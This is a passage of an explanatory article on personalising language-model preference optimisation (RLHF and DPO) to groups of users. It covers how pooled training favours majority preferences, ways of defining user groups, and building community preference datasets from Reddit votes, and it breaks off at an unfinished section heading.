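# Personalising Language Model Preference Optimisation to Groups of Users

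## How preference optimisation works and why it favours an average user

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. People see two answers to the same prompt (the text that a user sends to the model) and mark the one they like better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators into one dataset, without recording who preferred what, and train one model for everybody. To personalise preference optimisation to groups, the developer records which community or other set of users each comparison came from, and trains the model to fit each group's preferences separately.

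The case for personalising to groups of users starts from the fact that people who choose different answers often agree about quality. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that when readers ask for an explanation of a technical concept, some want a concise definition and others want detail and examples. A model trained on both kinds of reader mostly learns the majority's preference rather than a compromise, because of the arithmetic of the training objective.

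### From example answers to scores

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce high-quality example answers. In the standard next step, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt and human labellers choose between them. Each choice yields a preference pair, meaning a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred.

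Learning from such pairs requires some assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formulated in 1952, according to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026). Sports analysts use it to rank teams from match results. Every answer has a score $r$, and the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

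$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

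In practice a neural network supplies the scores. This reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number; developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding one layer on top. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is small when the preferred answer leads comfortably and large when it trails.

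The reward model then trains the language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model shifts towards whatever scores well. Without a brake it would drift into text unlike anything the labellers saw, where the scores are unreliable. So the objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

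Here $\pi$, the policy, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model this stage started from, usually the fine-tuned one. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy differs from the reference model, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised relative to the scores. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

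### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any given scores, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the score, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains serves as the answer's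 score. With the prompt left out of the notation, it is

$$s_\theta(y)=\beta\,\log\!\Big(\pi_\theta(y)\,\big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\Big),$$

that is, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is to give the answer than the reference model was. Putting this score into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

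Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The reference model restrains training, but it also affects which answers can be scored reliably. The score is undefined for an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the score is poorly calibrated where that probability is small. This presumably disadvantages any group whose favoured style of answer is one the reference model hardly ever produces.

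Both losses take only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, so neither has a variable for the person who chose between them.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a prompt and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes exactly when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.6$, that is, when the score difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. Anyone who knew this modest difference could recover the 60/40 split.

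The policy introduces the exaggeration. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, the odds of the trained model giving A instead of B are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, its odds are 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, so the optimal policy gives A about 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers: RLHF and DPO raise each answer's share of the vote to the power $1/\beta$. Typical values of $\beta$ lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. With an indifferent reference model the rule gives these shares for the majority's answer:

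| Share of people preferring A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

With no penalty, the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for cases where minority preferences almost disappear. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would restore the original proportions, but then one response in ten would be an answer that 90% of people reject.

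The 98% figure assumes that the reference model gives both answers equal probability, which real models seldom do. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's relative probability for one answer over the other was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect that length is the cause, since a long answer's probability is a product of more terms than a short one's. If the reference model makes B 99 times as likely as A, the same 60% majority for A raises A's probability to only about 37%. The formula also describes the end point of perfect training, and real runs often stop earlier. A deployed model's behaviour therefore reflects both the annotators' majority preference and the reference model's existing tendencies, neither of which depends on who is asking.

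### Noise or disagreement

Developers sometimes want a model to sharpen a majority. If the 40% who chose B were tired or careless, then a model that nearly always gives A has recovered the truth from noisy votes, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they accept that much of this disagreement is probably random error.

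Pooled preference data cannot distinguish users who each waver from users who disagree with one another. A hundred people who each choose A six times in ten produce the same dataset as sixty people who always want A and forty who always want B. A single Bradley–Terry fit treats both as noise around one agreed ranking, an assumption that Aiyer and Shao (2026) criticise in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* The resulting model works well if everyone wavers, because there is one typical user to serve, but if users disagree, it is wrong nearly every time for the forty who want B.

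Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's vote but isn't available to the reward model. Their main example is the annotator's identity. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant.

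They also prove that, with many possible answers, the scores fitted to pooled preferences rank each answer by the average share of votes it would win against the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A developer who pools preference pairs is therefore using a voting rule, probably without meaning to. For a single pair, this reduces to majority rule, as *Differential Voting* (2026) explains.

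Favouring the average user does not always maximise average satisfaction. Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and 40% prefer B by 4 points. B is better on average, by 0.4 points, but A wins about 54% of the pooled votes because the curve $\sigma$ flattens out, so a strong preference shifts a vote only slightly more than a moderate one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the loss in average satisfaction from RLHF and DPO can be severe in the worst case. They describe the single reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's votes at once.

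Making the output more varied does not solve the minority's problem either. In the 60/40 example, when the disagreement is genuine, a model that answers A 98% of the time gives about 60% of users the answer they prefer. A model that matched the population, answering A 60% of the time and B 40%, would do so for only 52%, because it would often give A to people who want B and B to people who want A. There are good reasons to want varied answers, and a single model serving people who disagree can have other objectives, but doing better for both groups at once requires some information about who is asking.

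### Everyone, a group, or one person

The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three levels at which a developer can model preferences: the general public, a group of users with something in common, and the individual user. Pooled preference optimisation works at the first level. At the second, the developer models each group's preferences separately, and at the third, each person's.

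Splitting the 60/40 example into groups shows what the middle level can gain. Suppose the population consists of two communities of equal size, one in which 90% prefer A and one in which 30% do. Overall, 60% still prefer A, and a single model fitted to the pooled preferences satisfies about 60% of people. If the model is instead fitted to each community separately, again with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an indifferent reference model, it almost always gives A in the first community and B in the second. This satisfies 90% of the first and 70% of the second, or 80% overall. A perfect model of each individual would satisfy everyone. Sharpening now happens within each community, so the 30% of the second who prefer A almost never get it.

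That arithmetic seems to favour adapting models to individuals, but the usual objection is a shortage of data. LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, which Aiyer and Shao calculate as fewer than three votes each. Telling a 60% preference from an even split with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly a hundred votes. *PersonalLLM* (2024) likewise describes most users' feedback as far too sparse to adapt a model to them. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, which is to find people with similar preferences and learn from them together. Cost and privacy are also reasons to use group data. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024),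 whose method *COMPO* works with Reddit communities, judged it infeasible for academic researchers to gather extensive data on individual users, and group data avoids the privacy concerns that individual feedback raises.

Evaluating a model only at the pooled level can hide errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct an extreme case with two groups of equal size, one preferring an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities matches the overall 50/50 split perfectly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. They also warn against dividing the population too finely, because a group defined by age, gender and religion together may contain very few respondents, and the estimate for it can then be mostly sampling error.

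The group level is a compromise between the error from averaging over people who differ and the error from having too few votes. How good a compromise it is depends on how alike the members are. The survey's formal definition avoids this difficulty by counting only the preferences that every member shares. In the second community above, where the split is 70 to 30, neither answer would count as the group's preference.

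### What deployed assistants do

Commercial assistants typically personalise in a different way, by placing information about the user in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation and sets the model's behaviour. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this practice and tests it against fine-tuning with real users. Some of the information comes from memory of earlier conversations, a feature that OpenAI overhauled for ChatGPT in June 2026, and some from standing instructions that the user writes once. ChatGPT limits these instructions to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, according to *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026).

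Standing instructions are practical because a provider can serve everyone with one set of model weights instead of storing separate parameters for each user. But those weights still come from ordinary training, and Gârbacea argues that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but struggle to change its underlying reasoning. Standing instructions also depend on users being able to say what they want. Kumar and colleagues doubt that they always can, since members of an online community vote on answers without giving their reasons.

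## What counts as a group

A developer who wants to fit a model to groups first has to decide who belongs together. There are four common ways of deciding:

- A community is a group that people join by choice, such as a subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums.
- A demographic category consists of people who share an attribute such as age, race or gender.
- A cluster is a group that an algorithm finds by looking for people who behave or write alike.
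- A hidden type is a set of people whose choices between answers fit the same scores. Nobody observes a type directly, so a statistical model has to infer it from preferences.

Ruth, an imaginary user, belongs to groups of all four kinds. She is 58, Hispanic, a college graduate, and active in the subreddits r/AskHistorians and r/Conservative. Suppose she asks in both whether the New Deal ended the Great Depression. In r/AskHistorians she wants a long answer that cites sources and explains where historians disagree, but in r/Conservative she wants a few sentences that argue from conservative premises. A grouping helps Ruth only if a model can use it to predict which of these answers she wants.

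### Communities that people join

New subreddits often form when some members of an existing one diverge from the rest. Kumar and colleagues list narrower topics, different values and different norms among the causes. r/AskHistorians and r/History attract similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians requires detailed academic answers with cited sources. r/Conservative differs from other political subreddits mainly in its members' values. A subreddit's name can therefore indicate to a model the expected length and sourcing of an answer in one case and political premises in another.

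People commonly belong to several communities, as Ruth does. According to *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), an interview study of Reddit users, subreddits are so easy to start or join that they often overlap in both topic and membership. In *All Who Wander*, Tan and Lee (2015) followed 157,000 people who had each posted on Reddit at least 50 times, and the median person had posted in 26 communities. These were unusually active users, about 6% of the total, so the typical member probably belongs to fewer.

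People also adapt somewhat to the community they are in. Tan and Lee took 25 posts by the same user from each of two communities. A classifier that saw only parts of speech, not topic words, matched each set of posts to its community 62.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. How much people adapt depends on the pair of communities. *ValueScope* (2024) reports that users change their formality more readily than their humour, but behave much the same in r/republican and r/democrats. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) found that some users of political subreddits were more toxic in one community than in another, perhaps partly because moderators differ. These studies cover what people write, so they are only indirect evidence about which answers people would choose to read.

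The community label works well for Ruth if it describes the setting of each request. A model that receives "r/AskHistorians" with one request and "r/Conservative" with the other can answer both as she wishes. If the developer instead assigns each user a single subreddit, the label will be wrong for one of her two requests. Her private chats with an assistant have no subreddit to use as a label.

### Demographic categories

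Ruth's age, ethnicity and education are the same in both forums, so no demographic label, however detailed, can help a model predict that she wants citations in one and a short argument in the other. Such labels might still improve a model's guess about her average preference, though Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that demographic labels did not significantly improve predictions of individual annotators' judgements.

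A deployed model also has to learn which category a user is in, and how it learns this affects its answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. The prompts asked for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race or gender through a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation or, for race only, African American dialect.

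For each prompt, the study measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer with no cue. If the cues were interchangeable, two different cues for a Black user would move the answers in the same way, giving a correlation near 1. The average correlation between different cues for the same racial group was about 0.66. For the same type of cue, the average correlation between Black and White users was about 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the group did.

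This instability can reverse a study's conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues compared outcomes for Black and White users in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least one cue showed Black users doing better while another showed them doing worse, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Comparisons by gender also produced opposite results in eight of the nine. For race, an evaluator who relied on one cue would have found a difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32% of the time.

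Part of the reason is that models rarely infer demographics from some cues. When asked to infer the user's race, LLaMA-3.1 identified Black users 99.4% of the time from an explicit statement, 14.5% from dialect and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. But a cue can change answers even when the model infers nothing about race from it. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of either other model, presumably because it was reacting to the wording itself.

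*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues across seven models and found that results under different cues were highly correlated overall. This is compatible with the findings of Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated the changes that each cue caused, whereas Weeber and colleagues correlated the models' results directly. Results depend heavily on the question, so they would probably look similar under almost any cue. Weeber and colleagues also found that the choice of cue could change whether groups appeared to receive different answers, and that explicit cues produced larger differences than subtle ones. They gave each of their ten user profiles a single attribute, because testing every combination of age, gender and race would have required too much computation. They therefore did not test a user like Ruth, who has all three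 attributes.

Both studies measured how models respond to signs of group membership, not what the members prefer. Developers can avoid the problem while collecting preferences by asking annotators for their demographic details, but they face it again when the finished model has to work out who a new user is. If Ruth writes more formally in r/AskHistorians than in r/Conservative, a model that guesses demographics from style could treat her as two different people, although her demographics have not changed.

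### Clusters found in behaviour or text

Researchers can group people by behaviour instead of demographics. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, did this with 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. They measured how often each annotator labelled tweets sexist, how often the annotator agreed with the majority, and how evenly the annotator's answers were split between the two labels. A standard clustering algorithm then used these measures to produce three groups of 75, 224 and 49 people, who on average labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist, respectively. None of gender, age, ethnicity, education or country was significantly associated with cluster membership.

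Clusters depend on the researcher's choices. For a separate set of Spanish annotators, the usual statistical criterion favoured two clusters. Mohammadi and colleagues used three, because the two-cluster solution grouped people who answered yes 7% of the time with people who answered yes 89% of the time. Their reason is sensible, but a researcher with other purposes could have accepted two.

Ruth's cluster also depends on the features. An algorithm that averages everything she has written will probably put her somewhere between the historians and the conservatives. One that clusters individual comments could separate her two settings. Even then, her writing may be a poor guide to what she wants to read, since someone who posts two-line questions in r/AskHistorians may want two-page answers.

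### Five groupings of the same Reddit users

Most studies fix one definition of a group at the start, which makes the definitions hard to compare. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) provides software that groups the same people in several ways and trains a model on each grouping. Both it and the benchmark CommunityBench treat communities as a middle way between one model for everybody and one for each person.

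They collected over 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to urban well-being and built profiles of 301,429 users. Then they grouped these users in five ways:

- by subreddit, assigning each user to the one where that user was most active;
- by shared participation, linking users who were active in the same subreddits;
- by text, clustering users whose comments had similar content;
- by a hybrid of shared participation and text;
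- by interaction, linking users who replied to one another.

Users qualified for a profile only if they had commented in at least two subreddits, so everyone in the data, like Ruth, had more than one community. But the subreddit grouping assigned each user to only one.

For each grouping, Ghaffari and colleagues trained one adapter on the ten largest groups together, with the group's name in the system prompt. An adapter is a small set of additional weights attached to an otherwise unchanged language model, here IBM's Granite 4.1-3B. They then used the model to generate replies. To measure how identifiable the groups were, they trained a classifier to predict from a reply which group the model was imitating. Random guessing among ten groups would score about 0.1. To measure how realistic the replies were, they used MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated text with that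 of real text. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Basis of grouping | Agreement with subreddits | Identifiability | Similarity to real comments (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | – | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Shared participation | 0.586 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Hybrid | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Interaction | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Text | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

A grouping's agreement with subreddits ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The more closely a grouping followed subreddit boundaries, the easier its groups were to identify and the less the replies resembled real comments. Both trends held without exception, but they come from only five adapters on a single base model.

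One likely reason for the trade-off is that the subreddit adapter exaggerated each forum's typical topics. Its mix of topics was about twice as far from that of real comments as any other adapter's. Overusing these topics would make replies less natural but easier for the classifier to recognise, because it relied on word frequencies. If so, a high identifiability score partly reflects exaggeration.

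Ghaffari and colleagues also trained a baseline adapter on all the data without distinguishing groups. Its MAUVE score of 0.239 was higher than that of any group adapter. However, the baseline's score was computed from 200 samples and each group adapter's from 2,000, so the scores are not comparable and the baseline's higher score is not a serious argument against grouping. According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), smaller samples give higher scores on average, and in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) every model tested scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024. This problem does not affect comparisons among the five group adapters, which all used 2,000 samples.

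RedditPersona trained its adapters with supervised fine-tuning and no preference optimisation, so the model learned to reproduce members' replies whether or not other members liked them. The results therefore show how well a model can imitate different kinds of group, but not which grouping would best predict the answers people prefer.

Preference optimisation can also distort a group's judgements after supervised fine-tuning has reproduced them well. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their three clusters. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of the cluster's own labels and some shared ones, the model for the cluster least inclined to label tweets as sexist applied that label to 21.4% of them, almost exactly the target of 21.5%. Adding DPO reduced this to 1.5%. In the model for the cluster most inclined to use the label, DPO raised the share from 64.6% to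 95.3%, against a target of 63.5%. The preference pairs came only from tweets on which the clusters disagreed, so DPO amplified their differences. Adding pairs from tweets on which all the clusters agreed eliminated the overshoot.

### Types inferred from preferences

Behaviour such as a high rate of yes answers is still only a proxy for preferences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, define a "user type" by the preferences themselves: people of the same type give similar scores to the same answers. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a way to find such groups. Their algorithm learns several reward models at once and assigns each person $i$ to the one that best explains that person's recorded choices:

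$$\hat f(i)=\arg\max_{k}\sum_{j}\log P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of person } i).$$

$P_k$ is the probability that reward model $k$ gives to a choice. The algorithm has to fit the assignments and the reward models together, because each reward model learns from the data assigned to it and the assignments are determined by the reward models.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version of this idea on 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a list of 16 numbers for each annotator, split the annotators into two clusters by the similarity of these lists, and trained a reward model for each cluster. A single model for all 21 picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time. The cluster models managed 53.2% and 52.7%. (The paper calls this figure a win rate, but it is the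 accuracy of a reward model, with no comparison between two language models' answers.)

These gains are too small to show that the clusters are real. All three models score close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the results have no error bars. The pooled model has only one overall figure, so it is unclear whether it would have done just as well on each cluster. The highest similarity that Shashidhar and colleagues mention between two annotators' 16-number lists is 0.45, but if the lists were random, about seven of the 210 possible pairs would exceed that. They describe the work as preliminary, and it is best read as a demonstration of the procedure.

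Hidden types can be found only if the data record who made each choice. Anonymous votes cannot separate lasting disagreement from wavering, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a further possibility: some people may have no preference and choose only because the interface requires it. They prove that an even split fits any of these explanations. Offering a "no preference" button reveals the undecided people. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement, through the formula

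$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

$D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people's votes on a pair differ, $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person's two votes differ, and $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, 60% of votes go to answer A, so votes from two random people differ 48% of the time. If each person chooses A 60% of the time, one person's two votes also differ 48% of the time, and $\tau$ is 0. If 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B, nobody's two votes differ, and $\tau$ is 0.96. Shirali and colleagues likewise show that with just two judgements linked to each person, one can approximate the average of all types' scores better than with anonymous data.

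This test would misjudge Ruth unless someone recorded which subreddit she was voting in. Suppose she judges the long and short answers about the New Deal twice, once in each subreddit. Her votes differ, so she appears to be wavering, although she knows what she wants in each place. Saravanan and colleagues suggest treating wavering as noise and averaging it away. If she gave both judgements in r/AskHistorians, the test would count her as perfectly consistent. Adding the subreddit's name to the prompt removes the problem, because a type's scores can differ from one prompt to another.

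## Turning a community's votes and reactions into preference data

Reddit publishes each comment's vote total and subreddit, so a developer can turn the totals into preference pairs for that community without paying annotators. The main difficulty is that a comment's total depends heavily on how many people saw it. Reddit also doesn't publish who voted, so a developer cannot use the data to identify hidden types of user.

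### Preferences, votes, replies and acceptance

Suppose Ruth reads two answers about the New Deal in r/AskHistorians and likes the longer one better. Reddit has no record of this preference unless she acts. If she upvotes the longer answer, its score rises by one. If she replies to the shorter answer to correct a mistake, she adds engagement to the answer she likes less. If she does nothing, both answers stay up, and someone who studies the thread later can conclude only that the community accepted them.

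*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. Those who do may not be typical members.

Replies and votes also favour different comments. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this on Reddit in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. The number of direct replies to a comment correlated strongly with the length of the discussion below it (0.86), but both correlated only weakly with upvotes minus downvotes (0.35 and 0.33). Comments that asked questions tended to start longer conversations. A developer who counted replies as preferences would therefore teach a model to keep users talking, which may not be what those users want from an answer.

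A thank-you is closer to a private preference than a vote is. The *personalization-reddit* dataset, which dipikakhullar extracted from Reddit archives, covers cases where someone asked a question and then thanked a commenter. It records the thanked comment as the asker's preferred answer, alongside the highest-scoring comment. Some thanks are only polite, and one asker's choice is weak evidence about a whole subreddit, so most work on communities uses votes.

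### Later comments with higher scores

Early comments have more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, corrects for this with a simple rule. Take two comments $i$ and $j$ that reply directly to the same post, with posting times $t$ and scores $s$. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Then

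$$t_i>t_j \ \text{ and } \ s_i>s_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad i \succ j.$$

The later comment counts as preferred if it has the higher score. If the earlier comment has the higher score, the rule yields no pair, because the head start might explain the lead. (One item in the dataset's documentation states the rule the wrong way round, but the description of the data fields confirms this version.)

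Imagine that the New Deal thread has four answers:

| Answer | Posted at | Score | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 40 | 4 |
| B | 9:30 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 11:00 | 90 | 25 |
| D | 15:00 | 20 | 15 |

Four answers make six possible pairs, and the rule keeps three: C over A, C over B, and D over B. Everyone who could vote for C could also vote for A, and A had two extra hours to gain votes, so C's lead over A cannot come from having been online longer.

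C's lead over A can still come from C's position on the page. Reddit usually shows comments with higher scores first, and by default it displays only the top 200 in a thread. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth, and comments probably show a similar pattern. Once C overtakes A, more people see C first, and its lead can grow for that reason alone.

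In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) found signs of this feedback in 3.16 million comments from 11 mental health subreddits. They simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already posted. Early comments did well in the simulation but even better in the real data, so having more time to collect votes could not fully explain their advantage. Reddit's sorting probably explains the rest, partly because it breaks ties in favour of the earlier comment.

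Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate each comment for qualities such as clarity, empathy and relevance. A comment's rank by upvotes had a correlation of only about 0.08 with these ratings. This is limited evidence against using votes, since members may value things GPT-4 did not rate, such as humour.

Public scores also cause herding, in which people vote as others have voted. When rayhou (2023) asked about Reddit's sorting in *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, SHP's creators accepted that both sorting and herding affect scores. They argued that a later comment that wins must at some point have overcome both effects, even if it benefited from them afterwards. They therefore consider the direction of the preference valid, although early voters have more influence than late ones.

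That argument works for an advantage that consistently favours early comments, but not for chance events such as a stray vote. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) report an experiment in which a program randomly gave 96,486 new Reddit comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. After four days, a single downvote had reduced the final score by 37.4% on average, not counting the program's own vote. A single upvote had no clear effect. Suppose ordinary voting would have given an early answer 40 points and a later one 30, so the rule would have produced no pair. If one stray downvote reduces the early answer's score by 37.4%, to 25 points, the rule records a preference for the later answer.

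The rule also makes the later answer the preferred one in every pair, so the first answer in a thread can never be preferred. Ye and colleagues found that comments from the first half hour were rated slightly lower in quality than those from the next half hour. A model trained on SHP could learn to favour features common in late comments, such as references to what other people have already said, whether or not readers like those features.

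Gao and colleagues compared only comments posted within an hour of each other and counted the one with clearly more votes as preferred, even if it was posted first. In the example thread, this keeps just one pair, A over B, which SHP's rule discards. The one-hour limit still allows A a 30-minute head start, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a head start early in a thread can matter a great deal.

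### How Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed

SHP's creators chose subreddits where people value answers for being helpful and at least partly objective. Kumar and colleagues wanted communities that disagree, so they applied the same rule to a different selection. Their dataset, ComPRed, covers 187 subreddits in five themes:

| Theme | Subreddits | Training pairs | Why preferences might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
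| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | Members' demographics |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | Values |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | Income and investment goals |
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | Specialisation |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | Specialisation and rules about sources |
| Total | 187 | 1,371,271 | |

Just over half of the pairs come from the gender and sexuality subreddits, and only 2% come from history. A single model trained on all five themes would learn mostly from the preferences of the gender and sexuality subreddits. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each theme, with the subreddit's name in the input.

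They started from Reddit threads in Dolma, a large public text corpus, whose Reddit data date from April 2023. They kept only direct replies to the original post, discarded usernames, and set aside 2.5% of the threads to supply test questions. Their filters then removed:

- posts that were not questions, and any text not in English;
- posts and comments with images, video, web links, mentions of Reddit users or the word "Reddit";
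- adult content and pinned posts or comments;
- comments that the original poster wrote, or that someone had since deleted or edited;
- pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other.

Finally, they required the preferred answer to have at least twice the other's score and kept at most five pairs per thread, chosen at random.

SHP's rule gives three pairs in the example thread. The 2:1 requirement removes D over B, because D's score of 20 is less than twice B's 12. The length filter then removes C over A, because C has more than six times as many sentences, which leaves only C over B. Ruth prefers long answers in r/AskHistorians, and C over A would have been the clearest evidence that other members do too. The length filter presumably stops a model from learning to prefer answers just because they are longer, but longer answers may be better in some communities.

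The filter on web links could have a similar effect. Any answer in r/AskHistorians that links to a source is missing from the data, though answers that cite books by title can remain. Moderation also hides some norms. If moderators delete unsourced answers, no pair will show that the community prefers a sourced answer to an unsourced one, even though sourcing is one of its firmest rules.

The 2:1 requirement makes accidental preferences less likely. It would reject the earlier pair in which a stray downvote left one answer with 25 points against 30. But the ratio doesn't show how many people voted. A score of 4 against 2 passes, although the difference may come from two voters, while 190 against 100 fails. Sorting can also inflate the ratio, since an answer that takes the lead then gets the best position.

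SHP's creators recommend both the ratio and the five-pair limit because a reward model trained only on the filtered pairs was more accurate on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5, despite having less training data. The filtered votes are therefore easier to learn from, but this test can't establish whether they are closer to members' private preferences, because its labels come from the same kind of votes.

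Without the limit of five, a few busy threads could dominate training. A thread with 50 comments contains 1,225 possible pairs, and one popular comment could appear in 49 of them. The model might then memorise comments from those threads instead of learning what the community likes.

### Net scores and estimated vote shares

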